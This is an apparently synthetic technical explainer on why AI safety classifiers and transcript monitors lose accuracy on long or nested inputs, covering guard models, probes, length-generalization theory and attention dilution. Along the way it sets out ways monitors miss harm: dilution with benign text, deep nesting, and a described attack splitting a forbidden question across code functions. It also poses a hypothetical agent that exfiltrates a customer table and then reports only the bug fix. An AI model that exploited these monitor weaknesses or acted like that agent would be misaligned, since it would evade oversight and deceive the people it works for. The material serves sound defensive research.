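# How learned safety checkers perform on inputs longer or more deeply nested than their training data

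## What safety checkers read, and what "longer" and "deeper" mean

A safety checker is a learned model that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and returns a verdict or a risk score. A company might use one to block requests for malware before they reach a chatbot, and another to block any answers that provide it. Developers trained most of these models on short, flat text, such as a question, a reply, or a conversation of a few turns.

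An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a second agent. Its transcript (the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results) can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. It often contains calls inside calls and data inside data. Length generalization means keeping accuracy on inputs longer than any in training, while depth generalization means keeping it on inputs nested more deeply than any in training. People tend to conflate the two because long transcripts are often nested too.

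### Three kinds of checker

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark text safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard models write the verdict as a word. A language model scores every possible next token before writing one, so the verdict depends on whether "unsafe" scores higher than "safe" at one point after the end of the input. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of guard models on long inputs, uses the gap between those two scores to measure how close a guard came to giving the other verdict.

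Other guard models classify text without generating any. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built LeanGuard, which turns the whole input into one list of numbers and applies three small classifiers to it to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot complied. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies a classifier to every token, which gives a running risk estimate while the chatbot is still writing.

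A prompted monitor is a general language model given instructions and a transcript. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the text to a fixed detection prompt, run the model and parse its reply. The reply is yes or no, so there is no score to adjust, only the prompt's wording. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

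An activation probe never touches the text. A language model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each stage of processing, and the probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, $x_j$ stands for the activations at token $j$ of $n$, and $w$ for a learned list of weights:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

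The probe flags the input when $\sigma(f+b)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, where $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Taking the mean is one form of pooling, which combines the per-token scores into one. A probe adds very little computation because the monitored model already computes the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier.

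Deployed systems combine different kinds of checker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which judges them using both another probe and a fine-tuned guard model.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

If a checker gives a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Recall is the fraction of harmful cases that the checker flags, and the false negative rate is the fraction it misses. The false positive rate is the fraction of benign cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but cannot reduce either.

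*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a small guard fine-tuned from BERT, a 2018 Google language model. At a threshold of 0.48, the guard caught 86% of the harmful text. At 0.13 it caught all of it, but the published accuracy and precision imply that the share of benign text it wrongly flagged rose from about 6% to 59%.

A busy service needs a low false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their early test systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection. Recall at such strict settings can be far lower than a headline score suggests. At a false positive rate of 1%, Na measured a recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for a guard that writes out its reasoning first.

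Developers usually set a checker's threshold on the text they have, which is short. If length by itself lowers scores, recall falls on longer inputs, even where the checker still ranks harmful transcripts above benign ones of the same length. False positives increase if length raises scores. So a recall figure at 100,000 tokens doesn't mean much without the false positive rate at that length.

### What a transformer does with a long input

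Nearly all current checkers are transformers, or take their input from one. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens. The model computes a query vector $q_i$ for the token it is updating, plus a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every token it can draw on. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

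$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The result is the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. This formula for the weights is the softmax. The weights are positive and add up to one, so whatever weight a new token receives comes off the tokens already there.

The attention formula does not depend on word order, so models use positional encoding to represent it. BERT has one learned vector for each of 512 positions and none for position 513. Most recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A rotation exists for any position, so the model can run on longer text, but its scores are not guaranteed to be sensible at distances absent from its training.

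A longer input gives each layer of a model more tokens to process but does not add layers. Llama 3.1 8B, the base for several guard models, uses the same 32 layers for a ten-word prompt and a 100,000-token transcript. The fixed number of layers could matter for nested text, where working out the outer structure may first require working out the inner one.

A model that writes out its reasoning partly escapes the limit, because each token it writes adds another pass through its layers. This seems to help little on today's benchmarks. Na fine-tuned the same base model both ways, and its accuracy was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. But Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps or rules that build on one another, and the benchmarks contain few such cases.

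### One transcript, five quantities

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a date bug in a shop's order form. It lists the files, opens the form's code, and runs the tests. It then takes a harmful step, copying the customer table to an outside server, before reporting that the bug is gone.

*AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a guard model for whole agent transcripts. The paper defines a step as an action together with the observation that follows it, and counts a transcript as unsafe if any step is unsafe. By that rule, this transcript has five steps and is unsafe because of the fourth. Suppose it has 2,000 tokens, and the harmful command takes up 40 of them, starting at token 1,200. Suppose also that each tool call is a data object containing a second object, the call's arguments. The nesting depth, which is the largest number of structures open inside one another at any point, is then 2.

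Each row below the original changes one quantity and leaves the other four alone.

| Version of the transcript | Total tokens | Harmful part starts at | Harmful share | Steps | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2% | 5 | 2 |
| Command twice as long, much longer tool results after it | **4,000** | 1,200 | 2% | 5 | 2 |
| Copying happens in step 2 | 2,000 | **300** | 2% | 5 | 2 |
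| Command five times as long, tool results cut to make room | 2,000 | 1,200 | **10%** | 5 | 2 |
| Same amount of text over more, smaller tool calls | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2% | **10** | 2 |
| A second agent does the copying, its call recorded inside the first agent's call | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2% | 5 | **4** |

In real transcripts, total length and the share of the text that is harmful rarely change separately. Adding benign text around a harmful passage increases the length and lowers the harmful share, and this fall in the share is called dilution. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built one test set that surrounds a harmful passage with Wikipedia text and another that repeats the harmful passage until it fills the same length.

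Measuring a harmful passage's position and its share of the input also assumes that the harm is in one place. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, with a word or so in each, and had the chatbot reassemble it, so there was no single harmful passage to locate.

Even the token count depends on whether it includes formatting. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 transcripts from research agents, contains 92 million tokens of message text, or 136 million including the JSON (a text format for nested data) in which the records are stored. The share of transcripts longer than 64,000 tokens is 70% by message text alone and 98.5% with the JSON included. About a third of what a checker reads in the raw records is JSON wrapping.

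### Three senses of "beyond training"

An input can fall outside a checker's training range by reaching positions that the base model was never trained on. BERT cannot process more than 512 tokens at once. Models with rotary position encodings can go past their training length, but their performance declines gradually, at an unknown rate.

An input can also be longer than any in a checker's fine-tuning data but still within the range its base model was trained on. *CompanionSafe* (2026) presents CompanionGuard, a guard model for companion chatbots. It was fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3 on inputs of at most 8,192 tokens, while the underlying Llama 3.1 model accepts about 128,000, roughly sixteen times as many. The model can process inputs between those two lengths, but CompanionGuard's fine-tuning didn't train it to judge them.

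Activation probes also face inputs longer than their training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts up to a million tokens, but Kramár and colleagues used long inputs only to test their probes, because including them in the training data raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results.

Finally, an input of ordinary length can have an unfamiliar structure. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data include prompts wrapped in JSON, XML or code blocks, so the training covers one level of wrapping. A JSON string containing a shell script with another JSON object inside it can be unlike anything in the training set, even if it is much shorter than the longest training prompt.

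A large context window, the longest input a model accepts, rules out only the problem of unseen positions. It doesn't show that a checker built on the model was trained to check inputs that long, and it isn't even good evidence that the model had much general training at that length. *TrajLong* (2026) trains a long-context model on agent transcripts mixed with a general corpus of roughly 30 billion tokens, in which 76% of the documents have fewer than 2,000 tokens.

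### Training lengths and transcript lengths

Several developers of guard models published a maximum training length in 2026. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a family of small, fast classifiers, has the shortest. *ExpGuard* (2026), a guard for specialized domains, has one of the longer ones.

| Guard model | Base model | Longest training input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *GLiNER Guard* | mmBERT-small or mDeBERTa | 384 |
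| Two guards in *Beyond Red-Teaming* | BERT and GPT-2 | 512 |
| LeanGuard, by Na | ModernBERT-large | 1,024 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Qwen3.5 | 1,200 |
| *ExpGuard* | Qwen2.5-7B | 4,096 |
| Guards in *Predict, Don't React* | several, up to 8 billion parameters | 8,192 |
| CompanionGuard, in *CompanionSafe* | Llama Guard 3 8B | 8,192 |

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, most guards fix their window at 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. It cites no source for that, and some documented windows are shorter or longer. In use, LeanGuard reads only 512 tokens, half its training length. Length matters most for *AgentDoG* in this group, but its training section gives only the base models and the learning rate, not a maximum length. Its test transcripts average 9 turns.

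All these figures are maximums, and typical safety data are far shorter. In the 17 public safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the average prompt length ranges from 8 to 182 words, and the average response length is at most 272 words. Na found that with a window of only 512 tokens, LeanGuard matched a much larger reasoning guard, and attributed this to benchmarks whose inputs are short or have the decisive content near the start. A guard that missed everything after the 600th token could still score well on such benchmarks.

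Agent transcripts are roughly as long as these limits or longer. The coding agents in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) produced transcripts with a median of 36,000 tokens. *TrajLong* reports means of about 83,000 tokens for coding and 66,000 for search. In *Interlock* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, the mean is 84,000 tokens over 28 assistant turns and 42 tool calls. That token count is about ten times the longest training input in the table, but the turn count is only about three times that of *AgentDoG*'s test transcripts.

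A transcript can also be longer than the text its agent reads at any one time. To generate training data, *K2-Horizon* (2026) lets the record of a search session grow to a target of up to 512,000 tokens, while the agent works from the system prompt, the first request and at most the latest 100 messages or 100,000 tokens. A checker that reads the whole record at once therefore has to handle more text than the agent did at any step.

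Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. This is well above the averages in the published collections, so it probably describes heavy use more than the typical session. A 500,000-token transcript is about 60 times as long as the longest training input in the table and nearly 1,000 times as long as a 512-token window. Prompted monitors can read a transcript of that size whole, but Martin and Roger found that they miss more in long transcripts. Earlier benchmarks for such monitors rarely went past 100,000 tokens.

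## When transformers extend a learned rule to longer inputs

The weakness that Martin and Roger found on long transcripts could be specific to monitoring, or transformers in general might apply what they learned less reliably as inputs grow. Researchers have mostly studied the general question on toy tasks, such as counting letters, because the correct answer is easy to work out at any length. Some rules carry over to longer inputs almost perfectly, while others fail on inputs only slightly longer than those in training.

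### Definitions and early results

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines length generalization strictly. The learner is given the correct outputs for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, and the resulting model must be correct on every input of up to $n$ tokens.

Work on ordinary text uses a looser standard. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) uses perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. A model passes if its perplexity beyond the training length never rises above the lowest value it reached within that length. As Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out, a model could pass by using only the most recent stretch of text. A safety checker that did this would miss a harmful step that came early in the input.

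Addition was an early test case. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers, and none could add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain point more training examples made little difference. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite this as a sign that model size and the amount of training data often don't determine whether a transformer generalizes to longer inputs.

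Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems generalized poorly to longer ones. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" helped a great deal. One task was parity, phrased here as a series of coin flips, which asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Given a few short worked examples, the largest version of Google's LaMDA model could follow the same steps on much longer questions. Including worked examples during fine-tuning helped on parity but not on a task about assigning values to variables. The researchers suspect that this was because the model could already solve longer parity problems before fine-tuning.

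In 2022, Delétang and colleagues tested neural networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. Huang and colleagues list that study among several that found parity hard for transformers. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared positional encodings and found that transformers without one did surprisingly well.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short program can solve in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations imitate what a transformer can do at any length. But they never fully formalized the language, so nobody could prove that a given task could not be solved in it.

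### Which rules carry over

Huang and colleagues proved a formal version of the conjecture using C-RASP, a more precise language. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet some condition, and it can add, subtract and compare these counts. It can also check which symbol is a fixed distance back, or whether a position falls in a repeating pattern, but it can't look up the symbol at a given position, such as position 37.

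One of their example programs looks for an "a" immediately followed by a "b". Suppose that "a" means an agent reads a password and "b" means it sends data out. The program works as follows:

1. At each position, count the "a"s exactly one place back, which gives 0 or 1.
2. Mark the position if that count is 1 and the current letter is "b".
3. Count the marks so far.
4. Accept the string if there is at least one mark at the end.

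On the string "bbaba", the program marks only the fourth letter, so it accepts. None of its lines depend on the string's length, so it works as well on five million letters as on five.

The theorem concerns an idealized learner that is given every correct answer up to length $n/2$. From the transformers with a context window of $n$ that reproduce those answers, it selects one close to the simplest, meaning one with few layers, small weights and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the correct answers, then for all sufficiently large $n$, every transformer the learner selects is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. This is because keeping the transformers simple leaves only finitely many algorithms they could be running, and each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once $n/2$ reaches the largest of those lengths, the training data rule out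 every wrong algorithm.

Huang and colleagues proved that no such program exists for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of "a"s is even. A single attention head shows the difficulty. If the head gives every letter equal weight, its output is the share of the letters that are "a". The "a"s are in the majority when that share is above one half, and this threshold is the same at every length. At a fixed length $n$, the share also determines parity, but the answer flips each time the share rises by $1/n$. That is every 0.02 at length 50 and about every 0.007 at length 150, so a network that learned the flip points for length 50 has the wrong ones for length 150.

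To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, and counted an output as correct only if it was right at every step. The models did well on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. Among the algorithmic tasks, the models succeeded at sorting and at copying strings without repeated symbols, but not at addition or at copying strings with repeats. The researchers chose each model's size and learning rate partly by its accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, so models chosen without that check might do worse.

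Under *AgentDoG*'s rule, a transcript is unsafe if any step is unsafe. This would be easy to write as a C-RASP program that counts the unsafe steps and checks whether there are any, so the theory gives no reason to expect trouble with the rule itself. But a real checker has to recognize an unsafe step in ordinary text, whereas in a toy task it would be a single known symbol. One of the languages on which transformers failed is closer to a hard case for monitoring. The task is to decide whether the last symbol other than filler was a "b", which is similar to checking whether the agent's last command about logging turned it off.

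Later work still uses C-RASP as its main tool. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks that C-RASP cannot express, though the guarantee for tasks it can express still assumes an idealized learner.

### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists but did not determine what it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates for transformers, covering models with one or two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They showed that for any long input, one can construct a short input on which the model behaves almost identically. For a one-layer model, the short input only needs to contain the tokens that receive attention in nearly the same proportions. A model that is right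 on all the short inputs must therefore be nearly right on the long ones.

The bound on the training length that a one-layer transformer needs grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, among other factors. With 100,000 tokens, a typical order of magnitude for a language model, that factor alone is $10^{30}$. This is an upper limit, and the length a model needs may be far shorter. In the paper's experiments on small transformers, the error levelled off as test inputs grew, and at a lower value when the training inputs were longer. These tasks required a number or a set of frequencies as output, rather than a verdict.

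For their result on average error, Izzo and colleagues must also assume that short and long inputs resemble each other. If long inputs contain tokens that never occur in short ones, no training length is enough. Agent transcripts differ from chat in content as well as length, since they are full of code, logs and tool output. We therefore can't rely on this kind of guarantee for a guard trained on chat, even if the bound were small.

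In March 2026, Yang and colleagues showed that no general formula can give the required length once there are two or more layers. For any polynomial equation, they can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient length, it could then test every string up to that length to determine whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all polynomial equations.

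The result does not rule out generalization on any particular task. It also assumes that attention's numerical precision can grow with the input, but real models compute with a fixed number of digits. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that a training length exponential in the program's size is always enough for generalizing to longer inputs and, in the worst case, necessary.

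In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound on how many training examples such models need from doubly exponential in the size of the program to singly exponential. They showed that whenever two programs differ, some string that exposes the difference has a short compressed form, in which a repeated block is written once with its repeat count, so there are far fewer strings to check.

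Their bound may explain a case that seemed to contradict the theory. In Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments, transformers extended rules like "more than 50 'a's" almost perfectly but failed on rules like "an even number of 'a's, and at most 50". C-RASP can express the even-number rule by checking whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. But that program needs 26 separate comparisons, and the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the limit of 50. The "more than 50" rule needs only one comparison. Its program grows with the number of digits in the limit, so the bound grows only polynomially. This explanation is plausible but unproved, because an upper bound can't show that the even-number rule really needs so many examples.

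### A few long examples or many short ones

A developer with a fixed budget of training tokens has to choose between more examples and longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies this trade-off for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. One of its tasks is to decide whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. If the alphabet has 15 letters, no string shorter than 15 letters can be a positive example. Only about three in a million random strings of length 15 are positive, compared with about 92% of those of length 75. A model trained on random strings of length 15 would therefore need hundreds of thousands of them, on average, to see one positive example.

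Their general result has the same form. Let $N$ be the number of random training strings, $K$ their maximum length and $s$ the number of letters in the alphabet. $C$ is a length at which any difference between the learned rule and the true one must already have shown up on some string. With high probability, the error rate on inputs of any greater length is then at most

$$\frac{B}{N \cdot p(K)}, \qquad p(K) = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right]$$

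where $B$ depends on the sizes of the models and on the level of confidence. The term $p(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ attempts that each succeed with probability $1/s$. Take a two-letter alphabet and $C = 10$. At $K = 10$, $p(K)$ is $1/1024$. At $K = 20$ it is about 0.59, so the same guarantee needs about 600 times fewer strings, or 300 times fewer tokens. Making the strings longer still gains almost nothing, because $p(K)$ cannot exceed 1.

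Henry and colleagues checked this on transformers trained in the ordinary way and tested at five times the training length. As predicted, using longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed. More complex rules required longer examples and more of them, while the transformer's size mattered little. The transformers were trained with yes-or-no labels, so these experiments are closer to a checker's job than most work on length generalization. Henry and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, and they say their constants are too large to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

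For a guard model, the result suggests using part of the token budget for long transcripts, especially if the relevant pattern rarely occurs in short ones. But the benefit depends on what the short examples lack. Kramár and colleagues' activation probes did about as well on long inputs whether or not their training data included any. If short text already contains everything a checker must recognize, longer examples may add compute without improving the checker.

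### Attention scores that grow with length

Huang and colleagues' proof assumes something that most transformers don't have. In the standard formula, the scores that set the attention weights have a fixed scale. Huang and colleagues instead multiply each score $s_{ij}$ by the logarithm of the input length $n$, which gives the weights

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ln n \cdot s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(\ln n \cdot s_{im})} = \frac{n^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m n^{s_{im}}}$$

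Suppose one token scores 2 points higher than all the others, which are tied. Under the standard formula, it gets 7% of the attention in an input of 100 tokens and 0.07% in one of 10,000. With the logarithm, it gets 99% and 99.99%. So the theory's transformers can concentrate on one token at any length, while ordinary ones would need a larger gap in scores as the input grows.

Izzo and colleagues make the same assumption for one-layer models. For two-layer models, they apply the logarithm only to the part of the score that depends on nearby positions. Without the logarithm, the influence of the most recent tokens would shrink toward zero as the input grew.

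The trained models in Huang and colleagues' experiments used standard GPT-2 code, which keeps the scale constant, and the theory still predicted which tasks would work. But those tests stopped at 150 symbols. The logarithm of the input length rises by only 28% between 50 and 150 symbols, but nearly triples between 50 and 100,000. The agreement at 150 symbols is therefore weak evidence about transcripts of 100,000 tokens, where attention to a short harmful passage can be diluted by far more benign text.

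### Changing how models represent position

One possible fix is to train a model on every position used in testing, even if the training inputs stay short. Huang and colleagues did this by shifting each training input to a random place within the longest window they would test, which trained all the position vectors up to length 150. The models still failed at parity, addition and copying with repeats, so untrained positions can't have been the only problem.

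Removing positional encodings avoids the problem of unseen positions. Huang and colleagues' models without them generalized to longer inputs on every formal language that has a C-RASP program that doesn't refer to position. Other rules need position. For example, a C-RASP program that accepts strings of "a"s of even length must use a repeating pattern of positions.

Experiments on language models of realistic size are harder to interpret because developers usually change several things at once. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested some of these changes separately in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They started from a version trained on inputs of at most 4,000 tokens. In the layers with rotary encodings, they limited attention to the nearest 4,000 tokens, which kept distances in those layers within the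 trained range. This change alone barely helped, as the model found a fact planted in irrelevant text every time at 4,000 tokens but never at 8,000.

Position rescaling with a method called YaRN was more effective. YaRN adjusts the rotations so that longer distances produce angles closer to those seen in training. Vasylenko and colleagues applied it to the finished SmolLM3, which has had further training on longer inputs, and measured how well the model learned a task from many examples in its prompt. Without YaRN, the score fell from 78.2 out of 100 at 64,000 tokens to 4.6 at 128,000. With YaRN, it was 83.3 at 128,000 tokens, 77.2 at 256,000 and 57.4 at 512,000.

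These tasks come from HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, and require the model to classify a new text. That text is short, and the input's length comes from the examples before it, whereas a safety checker has to judge the long text itself.

### Regularization and overfitting to length

Training for more steps can make a transformer worse on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues trained transformers with 400 million parameters on inputs of 2,000 tokens and, as training went on, tested them on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens from RULER, a set of tasks that mostly involve finding and combining information in long text. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero, performance peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55%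 higher, but by the end of training the score had dropped to almost half its peak. They interpret this as overfitting to the training length, which testing at that length would not reveal.

Dropout, an older technique, reduced the problem. It sets random activations to zero during training and enlarges the rest to preserve the average. Transformers usually apply it just before a step that normalizes the size of each activation vector. The extra variation makes the vector look larger, so normalization shrinks it too much, and the next layer receives different averages in training and in use. Vasylenko and colleagues removed this mismatch by moving dropout to after the normalization. They also designed a variant that preserves the spread of the activations as well as the average.

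The table gives their results for the 4,000-token SmolLM3 with limited attention, after a further billion tokens of training at the same length. The dropout rate was 30%. All scores are out of 100.

| Further training | RULER at 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Planted fact at 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
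| Dropout in the usual place | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 100.0 |
| Variant that preserves spread | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |

Finding a planted fact is the easiest of these tests, though doing it at 64 times the training length is still impressive. On the full RULER set, even the best model lost almost two thirds of its score by 32,000 tokens, and it also lost more than five points at the training length. A developer who checks a long-context guard by planting one conspicuous sentence could badly overestimate its performance.

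Vasylenko and colleagues also tested attention scores that grow with length, as the theory assumes. They trained SmolLM3 with dropout on 8,000-token inputs and gave it the same HELMET labelling tasks. Scaling the attention scores according to input length raised the task score by about eight points at 128,000 tokens and above, to 76.2 at 512,000. YaRN scored slightly higher at 256,000 tokens but almost 19 points lower at 512,000. Dropout and scaling probably fix different problems, since each helped when added to the other.

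An earlier study of addition found that a dropout rate of 20% severely harmed extrapolation. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the harm to where dropout is usually placed. Their own evidence comes from text prediction, retrieval, question answering and the HELMET labelling tasks. Guard models could overfit in the same way, because developers fine-tune them on short inputs, but these experiments did not include a guard model.

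### Recurrent models and unfamiliar states

Recurrent models handle length differently. They read one token at a time and compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. In the simplest form,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the state, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ control how much the model keeps and adds. The cost of each new token stays constant and there are no positions to run out of, so such a model looks well suited to endless transcripts. In practice, Mamba-2 and similar models often get much worse at predicting text soon after their training length.

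Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that this happens because long inputs produce states the model never encountered in training. Each training sequence normally starts from a state of all zeros and ends after a few thousand tokens. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. The failing models also depended too heavily on the first tokens of the input. Removing those tokens changed the next prediction substantially, even when they were thousands of positions back.

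Their remedy is to begin training sequences from other states. Random noise hardly helped, and noise matched to the average and spread of real final states worked only for the smaller models. Starting each sequence from the final state of a different sequence worked for models of every size. After 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, models trained on 2,048 tokens predicted text well up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 steps, they did so up to 128,000. Cutting long documents into chunks and passing the state from each chunk to the next worked about equally well, so the starting states seem to matter more than the long documents.

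A model could predict the next token well even after forgetting the start of its input, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also ran tests that require distant information. A model fine-tuned on 2,048-token inputs, with matched noise in its starting states, retrieved a five-digit passkey perfectly from inputs of 256,000 tokens. Copying improved less. Models trained on strings of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the characters right at length 300, or 47% with starting states taken from other sequences. Dropout helped a recurrent model too in tests by Vasylenko and colleagues. With it, Mamba-2 found a planted fact every time at 16,000 tokens, while the original model never did. None of these tests required a recurrent model to give a verdict on a whole input, so it is unknown whether a recurrent safety checker would benefit in the same way.

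## How benign text around a harmful passage lowers detection

A guard model that flags a harmful paragraph presented alone may miss the same paragraph in the middle of a long document. Part of the reason may be the document's length, because the model didn't see such late positions in training or overfit to the lengths it did see. But dilution, where harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input, could lower detection even in a model that handles every position perfectly.

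### Attention spread over more tokens

Suppose a guard is about to give its verdict, and one harmful token has an attention score 8 points above each of $n$ benign tokens, which are tied. The harmful token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+n}$$

Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the weight is 0.92 with 256 benign tokens and 0.08 with 32,768. Lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides every score before the exponential, can reverse this drop. Halving the temperature doubles the lead from 8 to 16 and raises the weight at 32,768 tokens to 0.996.

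In this simple model, $m$ harmful tokens instead of one have a combined attention weight of $me^8/(me^8+n)$, which depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$. If the harmful text grows in proportion to the benign text, its total attention stays the same at any length.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that attention must spread out as the input grows in any transformer that relies on softmax over the whole input. If $n$ is the number of tokens, $\delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores, and $\theta$ is the temperature, no token's weight can exceed $\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$. A model with a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within a fixed range, so $\delta$ cannot keep growing with the input, and the limit on each token's weight falls toward zero as $n$ increases.

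How soon this matters depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged about 5.7 across attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. At that spread, one token can get at most 7% of the attention among 4,000 tokens and 0.3% among 100,000. But the widest spread in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7, enough to single out one token in any input a model could process today. A few heads could therefore still single out a token in inputs far too long for the average head to do so.

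In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that, when all the other tokens have equal scores, a relevant token's score must exceed theirs by 6.9 among 1,000 tokens, and by 11.5 among 100,000, to receive half the attention. They also planted a one-line bug in a code repository, or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions, and added more ordinary code or entries around it. Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters became much less accurate at finding the error as the surrounding text grew.

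Letting the models write out their reasoning helped on short inputs but hardly at all on long ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that the model generates each new token using the same attention over the input, so the planted error can influence that token only as much as the attention weights allow. A monitor that reasons before giving its verdict would face the same limit, unless a reasoning step happened to attend strongly to the harmful passage.

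### Neutral text and competing text

The worked example assumes that the harmful token scores 8 points above the benign ones. If the gap were 16 points, 32,768 benign tokens would take only 0.4% of the attention. The effect of added text therefore depends on how close its scores are to those of the harmful passage.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of surrounding text on a lookup task. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. When the surrounding text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at up to 32,000 tokens. When it consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, the model answered 11% to 21% correctly at 8,000 tokens or more.

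Across five small models, the attention remaining on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until that attention fell to about 0.35, then the loss rose steeply. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so these are correlations, and they were much weaker in inputs without a conflicting code.

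The result contradicts an earlier argument that length alone lowers performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) hid all the filler from the model's attention but kept its positions, and performance still dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. When Liu hid the filler in the lookup task, accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but it did not fall when the same filler was visible to the model. Hiding the filler leaves a long gap in positions that was absent from the model's training, and this gap may have caused the drop. Visible blank space did lower one model's performance on general-knowledge questions, so length may still matter for tasks other than lookup.

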